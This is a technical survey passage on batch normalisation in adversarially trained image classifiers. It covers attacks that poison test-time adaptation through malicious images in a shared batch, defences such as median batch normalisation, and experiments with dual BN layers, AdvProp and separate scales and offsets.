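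This attacker knew that the network would adapt, but not which statistics it would use. Nandy and colleagues therefore made ten copies of the network, computed each copy's statistics from images with random noise within the budget, and attacked the average of their predictions. One copy worked as well as ten because the copies were nearly identical. But random noise may not shift the statistics as adversarial noise does, so the attack may have targeted a network slightly different from the one being tested. A fully informed attacker would recompute the statistics from the attacked images at every step. The result therefore shows that adaptation did no harm against this attack, but it is only weak evidence that adaptation helps.

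The benefit on common corruptions is much clearer. Adaptation raised the $\ell_\infty$ network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.2% to 51.7%, above the 49.0% of a standard ResNet-50 that was also adapted. Clean accuracy fell by two points.

Nandy and colleagues also obtained a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows about the network. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem gives an $\ell_2$ radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer. The method needs a network that tolerates heavy Gaussian noise, and the $\ell_2$ network had only 0.9% accuracy on such images. Recomputing the statistics on noisy images raised this to 47.3% and let Nandy and colleagues certify correct answers within a radius of 1 for 36.4% of their test images. They froze the statistics before certification,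 so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can contribute images to the batch that supplies the statistics.

### How a few images can change the rest

Suppose a channel has nine benign activations: −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.15, so an activation of 1 becomes 0.87 after normalisation. An attacker then adds an image that produces an activation of 20. The mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 6.1, so the benign activation of 1 becomes −0.16. If a rectifier follows, it sets this value to zero. The attacker has removed a signal from someone else's image without changing that image, and could do the same at every later BN layer.

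Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker contributes a few images to a batch of 200, knows the network's weights and can see the other images, as a malicious insider might, but cannot alter those images or interfere with training. In the main test, the malicious images could have any valid pixel values, and the goal was to make the network assign one particular benign image to a wrong class chosen in advance. The next table gives the attack's success rate in per cent against networks that recompute their statistics for each batch, at the middle severity of each corruption.

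| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 80.8 |
| 5% | 25.9 | 46.8 | 99.5 |
| 10% | 55.5 | 93.7 | 100 |
| 20% | 92.8 | 100 | – |

Methods that also update weights were only a little safer. When 5% of the ImageNet-C images were malicious, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six methods tested, although it exploited only the statistics. A variant designed to cause as many errors as possible raised the error on benign ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% when 10% of the images were malicious.

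Wu and colleagues then tested weaker attackers. When they limited each change to 8/255, which is almost invisible, the attacker had to control 16% of the batch to succeed nearly every time on ImageNet-C. When the attacker could not see the honest images and used training images as stand-ins, the success rate with five malicious images fell from 92% to 64%, but with ten it stayed at 100%. Assigning images to batches at random made little further difference. These last tests used only one type of corruption, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They do show that the attack can work without access to the honest images, though it still required the network's weights.

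### Defences that limit the batch's influence

Wu and colleagues tried three defences on ImageNet-C. The first was to start from an adversarially trained network. This lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Another defence mixes the stored statistics into the batch statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches. An attacker at test time cannot change the stored values, so including them limits the attacker's influence. Giving them 60% of the weight cut the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20% on the adversarially trained networks, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. The small loss is plausible, since Schneider's best setting for 128 images gave the stored statistics half the weight.

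Wu and colleagues also found that the attack shifts the statistics mostly in the later layers, so they used only stored statistics there. Protecting the last eight BN layers this way, in addition to mixing, lowered the attack's success rate against a standard network by about 40 points. Protecting 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points. This small loss is consistent with Benz's finding that the early layers provide most of the benefit of adaptation. Burns and Steinhardt used the same remedy for batches dominated by one class. Even with both defences, the attack still succeeded about half the time against a standard network with 10% malicious images, and a larger share of malicious images could restore much of its success.

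### Median batch normalisation

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch mean with the median. In the example above, the extra activation of 20 moves the mean from 0 to 2 but leaves the median at 0. Park and colleagues prove that a single value can move the mean by any amount, but that the median stays within the range of the values the attacker does not control, as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of all the values.

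Median batch normalisation (MedBN) computes

$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\eta)^2 ,$$

and uses these in place of the mean and variance. The second formula still averages squared deviations, so one outlier can inflate it without limit. In the example $\rho$ is 6.4, and the honest activation of 1 becomes 0.16. Its sign survives, but it is less than a fifth of its proper size. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread. This gave a stronger defence but lowered accuracy too much.

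MedBN was tested against Wu's attack at the highest corruption severity, with batches of 200. The table compares it with ordinary recomputed statistics and with Wu's defence, which mixes statistics and protects the last layers. All figures are percentages.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the batch | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Attack success, batch mean | 83.9 | 91.8 | 97.8 |
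| Attack success, Wu's defence | 33.9 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
| Attack success, MedBN | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Error without an attack, batch mean | 14.9 | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| Error without an attack, MedBN | 15.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 |

On batches without malicious images, MedBN lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point on the CIFAR datasets and by about three points on ImageNet-C. Its protection weakens as the share of malicious images grows. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack success rate rose from 7.1% when 5% of the images were malicious to 38.3% when 40% were. The theorem does not rule this out, because malicious images can still shift the median within the bounds it guarantees.

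Park's attacker knew the network, the benign images and the defence, which makes this a stricter test than Awais or Nandy applied. But the attack may have underperformed because it follows gradients. A small change to an activation leaves the median unchanged unless that activation is the median, so the gradient gives the attacker little information about how to shift the median. An attack that does not use gradients would show how much of MedBN's advantage is real.

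Discarding images the model is uncertain about before adaptation is a poor defence, because malicious images tended to receive confident predictions. When malicious images made up 20% of a batch, they made up at least 15% of the images that two such filters let through.

### Attacks with weaker assumptions

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the earlier experiments exaggerate the danger, because someone attacking a cloud service may know its original public weights but not the adapted weights or the images other customers send. Their attacker therefore trains a local imitation of the service, using its responses to the attacker's own queries. Under these limits, adaptation methods proved more robust than researchers had believed, although the new attack did more damage than earlier ones. Helpful practices included ignoring uncertain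 predictions, averaging weights over time and occasionally restoring some original weights. These practices mainly protect the weights, and an image left out of a weight update still affects the batch mean.

Results from later attacks are less reassuring. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies devices that each adapt a network and regularly pool their updates. An attacker with limited knowledge did less damage than one with full access but was still effective, and more frequent pooling made the attacks stronger. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, report a success rate of around 90% for an attacker who knows only the initial network. Their attack affects only images carrying a chosen mark, so the overall mix of predictions looks normal. They also report that it withstands existing defences.

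### Whose images should count?

The risk of taking statistics from the test batch depends on who supplies the images. A car that adapts to its own camera frames shares its statistics with no other user. A cloud service that pools its customers' images lets each customer affect the others' results. The service could form a separate batch for each customer, but smaller batches give noisier statistics. It could also compute the statistics once from images it trusts and keep reusing them. Nado and Benz both found that reused statistics work nearly as well as fresh ones, but only while the corruption stays the same.

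The safest form of adaptation combines the stored statistics with those of a single image, so no image can affect the prediction for another. Schneider and colleagues found that even this improves robustness, and they recommend adapting whenever a system is likely to receive unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, single-image adaptation gives a little over a third of the improvement in mCE from adapting to the whole test set. To get the rest, an operator has to trust the other images in the batch.

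## Separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images

Images in a batch also affect one another during training, when BN always uses batch statistics. This matters most in hybrid adversarial training, where each batch contains clean images and attacked copies of them. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* showed on ImageNet that including the clean images can remove much of the robustness that the attacked copies provide.

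### Clean images in adversarial training

The network was a ResNet-152. As in the experiments on retuning its BN layers, the attack had a budget of 16/255 and targeted one randomly chosen wrong class. It used 30 PGD steps during training and 2,000 in the main test. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when every training batch had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when the batches had only adversarial images.

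Robust accuracy rose unevenly as clean images were removed. It fell to 15.3% with 40% of them removed, then rose to 29.1% with 60% removed and 32.1% with 80% removed. Clean accuracy fell at every step, from 78.0% with all the clean images to 62.3% with none. The network was therefore worse on both measures with 40% removed than with none removed. A simple trade-off between clean and robust accuracy cannot explain this, although some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

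A short attack would have led to the opposite conclusion. Under ten PGD steps, the network trained on both clean and adversarial images was more accurate than the one trained only on adversarial images, at 56.2% against 52.5%. By 100 steps it was less accurate. Between 500 and 2,000 steps its accuracy fell from 26.6% to 20.9%, while that of the network trained only on adversarial images fell by 0.4 points. The first network's accuracy was still falling when the test ended, so its true robustness may be even lower.

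Robust accuracy also depended on the number of attack steps used in training. With only five steps, it dropped to zero for the network trained on both clean and adversarial images, but only to 35.9% for the one trained on adversarial images alone.

### The two-domain hypothesis

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* attributes these results to BN. It hypothesises that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, as photographs and drawings do. Two earlier findings motivated this hypothesis: adversarial changes make a network's internal activations noisier, and several research groups had trained classifiers to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. If the hypothesis is right, no single mean and variance can suit a batch that contains both.

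Suppose that in one channel the activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for clean images, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 for adversarial images. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.75, which is the average of the two variances (2.5) plus 0.25 for the distance between the means.

| | Clean mean | Clean variance | Adversarial mean | Adversarial variance |
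|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Normalised with shared statistics | −0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| Normalised with separate statistics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When clean and adversarial images share normalisation statistics, the next layer has to work with two distributions. Separate statistics give both kinds of image the same mean and variance before they reach that layer.

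The running statistics of a ResNet-152 trained with separate layers are consistent with this hypothesis. In 20 randomly chosen channels of one block, the clean and adversarial statistics differed clearly, and the adversarial means and variances were larger. But this network also had separate scales and offsets, which could themselves have made the activations differ. Zhang and colleagues later disputed the hypothesis.

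### A training step with two sets of layers

The remedy is dual BN, which other papers call mixture, auxiliary or split BN. Each BN layer in the network becomes a pair, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. All the convolutions, and the final classification layer, remain shared. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack the network to make an adversarial copy of each image. During the attack, the network uses its adversarial BN layers.
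3. Pass the clean batch through the shared convolutions and the clean BN layers, which normalise with the statistics of the clean images alone. Compute the loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through the same convolutions and the adversarial BN layers. Compute the loss again.
5. Add the two losses and update all the weights by gradient descent.

If $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ stand for the scales and offsets of the clean and adversarial layers, and $\theta$ for all the shared weights, the total loss is

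$$\mathcal{L} = L(\theta, \phi_c, x, y) + L(\theta, \phi_a, x+\delta, y).$$

The shared weights appear in both terms, so the filters are trained on both kinds of image. Each set of scales and offsets appears in only one term, so it is trained on one kind of image. Each set of normalisation layers also keeps its own running statistics for use after training.

### Results with separate layers

The next table compares the ResNet-152s in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. The last three columns give accuracy under attacks of different lengths, and all figures are percentages.

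| Training images and normalisation | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only, BN | 78.9 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial only, BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Both, shared BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Both, dual BN, using the clean layers | 79.3 | – | – | – |
| Both, dual BN, using the adversarial layers | 64.4 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| Both, group normalisation | 67.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 39.0 |

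When it used its adversarial layers, the dual network was almost as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images. It also matched the clean accuracy of a network trained only on clean images when it used its clean layers. Dual BN thus comes close to storing two networks in one set of filters. Clean and robust accuracy still conflict, because switching to the adversarial layers lowers clean accuracy by 15 points.

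One set of filters can serve both clean and adversarial images, which agrees with the earlier finding that retuning only the BN layers of an adversarially trained network recovers much of its clean accuracy.

Group normalisation, which never pools statistics across clean and adversarial images, gave nearly the same robustness with a single set of layers. The network using it was also 3 points more accurate on clean images than the dual network using its adversarial layers. In this comparison, group normalisation would therefore be slightly better for an engineer who needs one network for both kinds of image, and it would remove the need to choose between layers.

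Shared BN does not always fail. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255, the ImageNet network stayed robust even when its training included clean images. Other researchers had reported the same for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The proposed reason is that a smaller budget or a simpler dataset leaves a smaller gap between the two domains. Zhang and colleagues found that the robustness PGD measures after hybrid training can almost vanish under AutoAttack, so these exceptions need testing with strong attacks.

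### Running statistics in the last epochs

Batch normalisation uses batch statistics in training and running statistics in use. In ordinary training the two usually agree by the end, so the switch does little harm. In a further experiment on the ResNet-152 trained on adversarial images, the batch and running means matched, but the variances still differed in some channels.

The remedy was to normalise with the stored running statistics during the last ten of the 110 training epochs, so that the weights could adjust to the statistics the network would use afterwards. Robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2% for training on adversarial images alone, and from 38.3% to 39.9% for dual BN. It rose in all 12 combinations of training method and attack length tested, without adding training time. Part of the loss of robustness that BN seems to cause in adversarial training may therefore come from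 this mismatch, which separate layers do not correct.

### AdvProp and recognition of ordinary images

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used dual BN to try to make networks better at recognising ordinary images, treating adversarial images as extra training data. Their method, AdvProp, discards the adversarial BN layers after training, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one. During training, the extra layers add only 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7, the largest in a family of convolutional networks that runs from B0 to B7.

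The idea for AdvProp came from a simpler experiment. An EfficientNet-B3 trained only on adversarial images classified 78.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Training on adversarial images first and clean ones afterwards recovered most of the loss. For the larger B7, this sequence gave 84.8%, slightly better than the 84.5% from ordinary training. The network evidently learned something useful from adversarial images, but later training on clean images might have overwritten part of it. AdvProp trains on both together to avoid this.

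Xie and colleagues used attacks with budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, much weaker than those in the ImageNet robustness experiments. The table shows their results for EfficientNet-B7 as accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, which is measured by mCE (lower is better).

| | Clean images only | Both, shared BN | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
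| ImageNet-A | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

On ordinary ImageNet, nearly all of the gain comes from adding adversarial images, and separate BN layers add only 0.1 points. On ImageNet-C, mCE improves by 6.5 points, with 3.4 from adding adversarial images with shared BN and 3.1 from separating the layers. Clean accuracy rose by less than a point, which is too little to explain the improvement on ImageNet-C.

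Unlike test-time adaptation, AdvProp improves performance on corrupted images while classifying each image separately with fixed statistics. It therefore needs no batch of similarly corrupted images, and an attacker cannot use one image to change the predictions for others. Xie and colleagues suggest that AdvProp networks learn richer features, including more information about global shape. The clean layers also have their own scales, so they can weight each shared filter to suit ordinary images.

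Separate layers mattered more for smaller or older networks. On ImageNet, AdvProp beat training with shared BN by 0.9 points for EfficientNet-B0. The difference was larger for ResNets, where adversarial images lowered accuracy with shared BN but raised it with AdvProp. A ResNet-50 reached 76.7% with clean images only, 73.5% with adversarial images and shared BN, and 77.1% with AdvProp. For a ResNet-152, the figures were 79.0%, 77.0% and 79.8%.

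Xie and colleagues measured the gap between clean and adversarial images by classifying clean images with the adversarial layers, which they normally discard. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for the larger B7. They infer that a larger network represents clean and adversarial images more similarly, and so needs separate layers less. However, switching layers changes the scales and offsets as well as the statistics, so the comparison does not isolate a difference in the images' distributions.

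The best attack strength also depended on network size. B0 did best with a budget of 1/255, while B7 did best with 4/255 among the budgets tested on every network. When the budget rose to 6/255, B7 improved slightly to 85.3% with AdvProp but fell to 85.0% with shared BN. The two-domain hypothesis predicts this, since a stronger attack should move the adversarial images further from the clean ones, but the differences are only tenths of a point.

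AutoAugment, a standard way of altering training images by rotating them or changing their colours, may shift their statistics, as adversarial changes do. Xie and colleagues therefore tried three sets of BN layers, one each for unaltered, altered and adversarial images. This raised B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% and left B7's at 85.2%, so the smaller network again benefited more.

### Medical images

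Doctors have reason to care about a network's accuracy, its robustness and whether they can see why it reached its answer. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on chest X-rays, CT images of lung tumours and MRI scans of knees. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training that used either one set of BN layers or dual BN. The attack budget was small, about 1.3/255.

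They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a diseased case a higher score than a healthy one. With one set of BN layers, adversarial training lowered the AUC considerably on the small CT and MRI datasets and less on the X-ray dataset, which had 191,027 training images. With dual BN, the AUC was not significantly different from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

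"No significant difference" is weak evidence of equal accuracy here, because the X-ray test set had only 202 images and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. A second test, on 22,433 X-rays from a different institution, is more convincing. In that test, the dual BN network closely matched the ordinary one and beat the network with one set of layers. Both tests used unaltered images, so they do not show that the network is accurate and robust with the same set of layers.

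Six radiologists then rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. They used a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (clearly points to the disease). Each radiologist rated maps for 100 images of each type.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set of BN layers | Adversarial training, dual BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
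| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement on X-rays and CT images, and dual BN produced most of it on MRI scans. Even the best average rating was below 3, the score for a definite but partial match. The six raters were co-authors of the paper, so an independent panel would give stronger evidence.

### A setting for robustness

Some systems need different levels of robustness at different times. A self-driving car might need more protection in a hostile environment, even if that lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a network whose user can adjust this trade-off after training with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

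The hybrid training loss weights adversarial images by the same $\lambda$ and clean images by $1-\lambda$. During training, each image gets a random value of $\lambda$ from a short list, and the network receives that value as an extra input. Small additional networks convert it into a scale and an offset for every channel, which they apply after each BN layer. The network learns to behave differently at different values of $\lambda$.

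The first version, with ordinary BN, worked badly. Wang and colleagues then trained separate ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 at fixed values of $\lambda$ and compared the running statistics in the last BN layer. The statistics for all values above 0 largely overlapped, but those for $\lambda = 0$ were different, even from those for $\lambda = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second set of BN layers and used one set for $\lambda = 0$ and the other for every higher value.

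On SVHN, a single network with separate BN layers ranged from 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy to 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy. With one shared set of BN layers, changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 had almost no effect, with robust accuracy staying near 62% and clean accuracy below 94%. Shared BN had the opposite problem in the ImageNet experiment, where the network kept its clean accuracy and lost robustness. The robustness figures come from seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues also tested 20-step PGD and two other gradient attacks, but not AutoAttack.

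Unlike the original dual BN procedure, their rule chooses layers according to the setting rather than the image. At intermediate settings the loss includes clean images, which go through the same BN layers as the adversarial ones. The network works even though these layers have to handle a mixture. This suggests that it is enough to separate purely clean training from any training that involves attacks, without giving each kind of image its own statistics.

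*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends this design to networks that can run at several widths, so that small devices can use fewer channels. Each width has its own pair of clean and adversarial BN layers, and SOLAR also gives each width its own output layer. On CIFAR-10, SOLAR raised clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points and robust accuracy under seven-step PGD by up to 7.7 over a network that also used dual BN, so the gain comes from the separate output layers.

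### Choosing the layers at test time

A network with two sets of BN layers has to use one set for each new image, but nobody can be sure whether that image is adversarial. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* therefore reports clean accuracy (79.3%) and robust accuracy (38.3%) from different sets of layers. A user cannot get both accuracies without knowing which images an attacker has altered.

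Separate BN layers avoid this problem when the source of an image is known. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) gave one ResNet-34 a separate set of BN layers and a separate output layer for each of five datasets. The user states which dataset an image belongs to, but an attacker does not label adversarial images as such.

AdvProp avoids the choice between layers by always using the clean ones, which suits ordinary and corrupted images but defends poorly against adversarial images. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) train with both sets but keep only the adversarial layers afterwards. To make these layers accurate on clean images too, they add a term to the training loss that pulls the network's internal representation of each adversarial image towards that of its clean original. The clean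 layers produce this target during training.

Waseda and colleagues measured how much the separate layers contributed, using a version of their method without most of its other components. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| | Shared BN, clean | Shared BN, attacked | Separate BN, clean | Separate BN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 48.0 |
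| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.3 | 41.2 | 87.1 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.2 | 19.7 | 62.4 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 61.7 | 20.7 | 62.7 | 24.3 |

Separate layers improved both measures in all four cases, with only one set used at test time. These results are firmer evidence than the earlier PGD results because they used AutoAttack. They also support the claim that shared BN can work on small datasets, since the networks with shared layers kept substantial robustness. The additional loss term may have helped these shared-layer networks by making their internal representations of clean and adversarial images more similar.

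With the full method, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 87.9% clean accuracy and 52.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD. When Waseda and colleagues switched it to the clean BN layers, clean accuracy rose to 92.8% and accuracy under attack fell to 2.0%. The filters were the same in both tests, so using the wrong BN layers can remove nearly all of a network's robustness even when its filters are robust.

These four figures show how much depends on the choice. If a share $p$ of the incoming images is adversarial, the clean layers give higher overall accuracy when

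$$(1-p)\,(92.8 - 87.9) > p\,(52.1 - 2.0),$$

which holds for $p$ below about 9%. For the ImageNet ResNet-152, where the robust layers cost 15 points of clean accuracy, the threshold would be about 28% if the clean layers had no robustness at all. But average accuracy is the wrong measure where a single successful attack could do serious damage, and the attacker decides how many images to alter.

A detector could choose the layers for each image, since earlier work had shown that classifiers can often recognise adversarial images, but it would have to be very reliable. Suppose a detector for the CIFAR-10 network never mistakes a clean image for an adversarial one but misses one adversarial image in ten. Compared with always using the robust layers, clean accuracy rises by 4.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 5.0, to about 47%. This assumes the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker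 who knows about it can look for changes that fool both the detector and the clean layers, and if most of these attacks succeed, robust accuracy will fall towards 2%.

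## Which part of the separate layers matters

Dual BN duplicates the normalisation statistics as well as the scale and offset. Under the two-domain hypothesis, the benefit comes from separating the statistics, but an experiment that duplicates both parts cannot test this. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained networks that duplicate only one part.

### Separating the statistics from the scale and offset

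Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and adversarial ones made with ten-step PGD. One version normalises all the images with the statistics of the mixed batch, then applies one scale and offset to the clean images and another to the adversarial ones. Another version normalises each kind with its own statistics, then applies the same scale and offset to both. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order.

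| | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared BN | 88.1 / 49.8 / 7.0 | 93.7 / 29.9 / 0.5 |
| Dual BN, adversarial layers | 82.8 / 51.3 / 46.2 | 61.8 / 31.7 / 23.1 |
| Separate scale and offset only, adversarial set | 81.9 / 51.0 / 44.6 | 60.0 / 30.9 / 23.4 |
| Separate statistics only, adversarial set | 85.5 / 49.4 / 43.0 | 55.9 / 21.9 / 10.6 |
| Separate statistics only, clean set | 89.2 / 49.5 / 43.0 | 86.4 / 1.1 / 0.0 |

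At the larger budget, a separate scale and offset gave as much robustness under AutoAttack as full dual BN, while separate statistics gave less than half as much. (Another of Zhang's tables puts dual BN at 22.5% instead of 23.1%, so differences of this size mean little.)

At the smaller budget, either change alone produced more than 90% of dual BN's improvement over shared BN. Adding the second change gains only two or three points, so separate statistics help but are not necessary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate statistics help less at 16/255 because training is much harder at that budget.

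At 8/255, the network with separate statistics (last row of the table) was as robust with its clean statistics as with its adversarial ones, and almost 4 points more accurate on clean images. The paper does not emphasise this result, but it is useful because an engineer could use the clean statistics for every image without knowing which images an attacker had altered. Compared with dual BN's adversarial layers, this gains 6.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.2 points of robust accuracy. Dual BN's clean layers had only 0.1% robust accuracy. The advantage disappears at 16/255, where the clean statistics gave no robustness.

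### Why a short attack misses the failure

AutoAttack shows that shared BN is much less robust than dual BN, although it looks almost as robust under ten-step PGD at both budgets. At the smaller budget, the accuracy of shared BN falls from 49.8% under PGD to 7.0% under AutoAttack, which also casts doubt on earlier reports that networks with shared BN stay robust on CIFAR-10.

The attack that Zhang's group used in training also had ten steps. Testing a model with the attack it was trained on can greatly overstate its robustness, as the ImageNet experiments in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* show. A ResNet-152 with shared BN, trained against ten-step attacks, had 56.6% accuracy under ten steps and 3.2% under 2,000. Training against longer attacks improved accuracy under 2,000 steps, which the next table gives in per cent.

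| Steps in the training attack | Shared BN | Dual BN, adversarial layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| 30 | 20.9 | 38.3 |

One possible explanation is that a network can lower both parts of the hybrid loss by learning to recognise the pattern that the training attack leaves in an image, then classifying images with that pattern in one way and all other images in another. A longer or different attack may not leave the pattern, and the network would then process the attacked images as if they were clean. Dual BN removes the incentive for this, because the adversarial layers never receive a clean image in training. This explanation fits the figures, but neither group tested it.

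### Training with the wrong statistics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial images need their own statistics, first in a network trained only on adversarial images. At each step they passed the clean originals through the network, without including them in the loss, and used their means and variances to normalise the adversarial images. This should have lowered robust accuracy if adversarial images needed their own statistics, but accuracy under ten-step PGD was about the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

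Swapping the statistics for clean and adversarial images in hybrid training with dual BN gave 59.6% clean accuracy and 22.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.8% and 22.5% for ordinary dual BN.

Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial images can use either clean or adversarial statistics, yet a network that uses the statistics of a mixture has almost no robustness. The scale and offset explain the difference. In the exchange experiment, each kind of image still had its own scale and offset, which shared BN does not provide. A network with mixed statistics but separate scales and offsets was as robust as one with dual BN.

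### How far apart are the statistics?

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* provided the main visual evidence for two domains by plotting the running statistics of a dual BN network. Zhang and colleagues argue that the plot is flawed because the statistics recorded by one BN layer depend on the scales and offsets of the BN layers before it, and dual BN has two sets of these.

Suppose that clean and adversarial images produce identical activations in a channel, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 after normalisation. Suppose also that the clean layer has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, while the adversarial layer has a scale of 2 and an offset of 1. Their outputs then have means of 0 and 1, and variances of 1 and 4. If these values reach the next pair of BN layers unchanged, the statistics stored there will differ even though the original activations were identical.

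To separate the two influences, Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through both sets of layers and recomputed the statistics. Clean and adversarial images had very similar statistics when they used the same scales and offsets, but very different statistics when these differed. With the adversarial scales and offsets, the Wasserstein distance between the clean and adversarial statistics was close to zero in every layer of the network.

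They also compared adversarial changes with random noise, using a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images. Noise of up to 16/255 lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, and an attack with the same limit lowered it to zero. Both shifted the normalisation statistics by similar distances, so the size of the shift does not indicate how much harm an attack does. This agrees with Walter's finding that new statistics alone gave no robustness.

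Clean and adversarial images can have different distributions even if the gap in their means and variances is small. For example, two sets of activations can have equal means and variances but differ in which channels are active together. The classifiers that distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, which helped to motivate the two-domain hypothesis, may use such differences. Zhang's results undermine the claim that a large gap in BN statistics causes hybrid training to fail, but not the broader claim that the images differ.

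### Swapping the parts after training

Zhang and colleagues also took a trained dual BN network and recombined its parts. The next table gives accuracy first under ten-step PGD and then under AutoAttack. All results use the adversarial scale and offset.

| Statistics used at test time | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the adversarial layers | 51.3 / 46.2 | 31.7 / 22.5 |
| Stored in the clean layers | 17.1 / 9.2 | 10.0 / 9.8 |
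| Recomputed on clean images, with the adversarial scale and offset | 51.8 / 46.6 | 32.7 / 24.4 |

Taking the statistics from the clean layers removed most of the robustness because those statistics describe activations from a differently scaled network. The network does not need statistics from adversarial images. As the last row shows, statistics from clean images work well if they are collected while the network uses the adversarial scales and offsets.

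Guessing among ten classes would also give about 10% accuracy, so the mismatched network may have stopped working on all images, not just adversarial ones. Similarly, Walter and colleagues got only 22.9% accuracy on clean images when they retuned the scale and offset without updating the statistics.

When the network used the clean scale and offset, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.5%, whichever statistics it used. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scale and offset determine robustness at test time. An engineer can therefore refresh the statistics of a robust network with clean images alone.

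### Separate parameters on ImageNet

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had already reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022). They compared dual BN with adapters, small sets of parameters that let one network handle several kinds of data while sharing all its other parameters. Their attacks had a budget of 4/255 and counted as successful if the network chose any wrong class.

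A ResNet-50 with dual BN reached more than 34% robust accuracy. With shared BN, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero by the end of training. A third version kept one set of statistics but gave each kind of image its own scale and offset, and it matched dual BN.

Unlike Zhang's version, the third version always normalised the adversarial images during training with the accumulated running statistics, not with those of the current batch. This could itself have helped, since *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* found that training with running statistics in the last epochs improved robustness. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the scale and offset less cleanly than Zhang's, but it still shows that adversarial images do not need a separate set of statistics.

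Layer and group normalisation provide stronger evidence, because networks that use them should stay robust if mixed statistics are the whole problem. Rebuffi and colleagues found that ResNet-50s with these layers also lost nearly all their robustness by the end of hybrid training. Giving each kind of image its own scale and offset restored their robustness.

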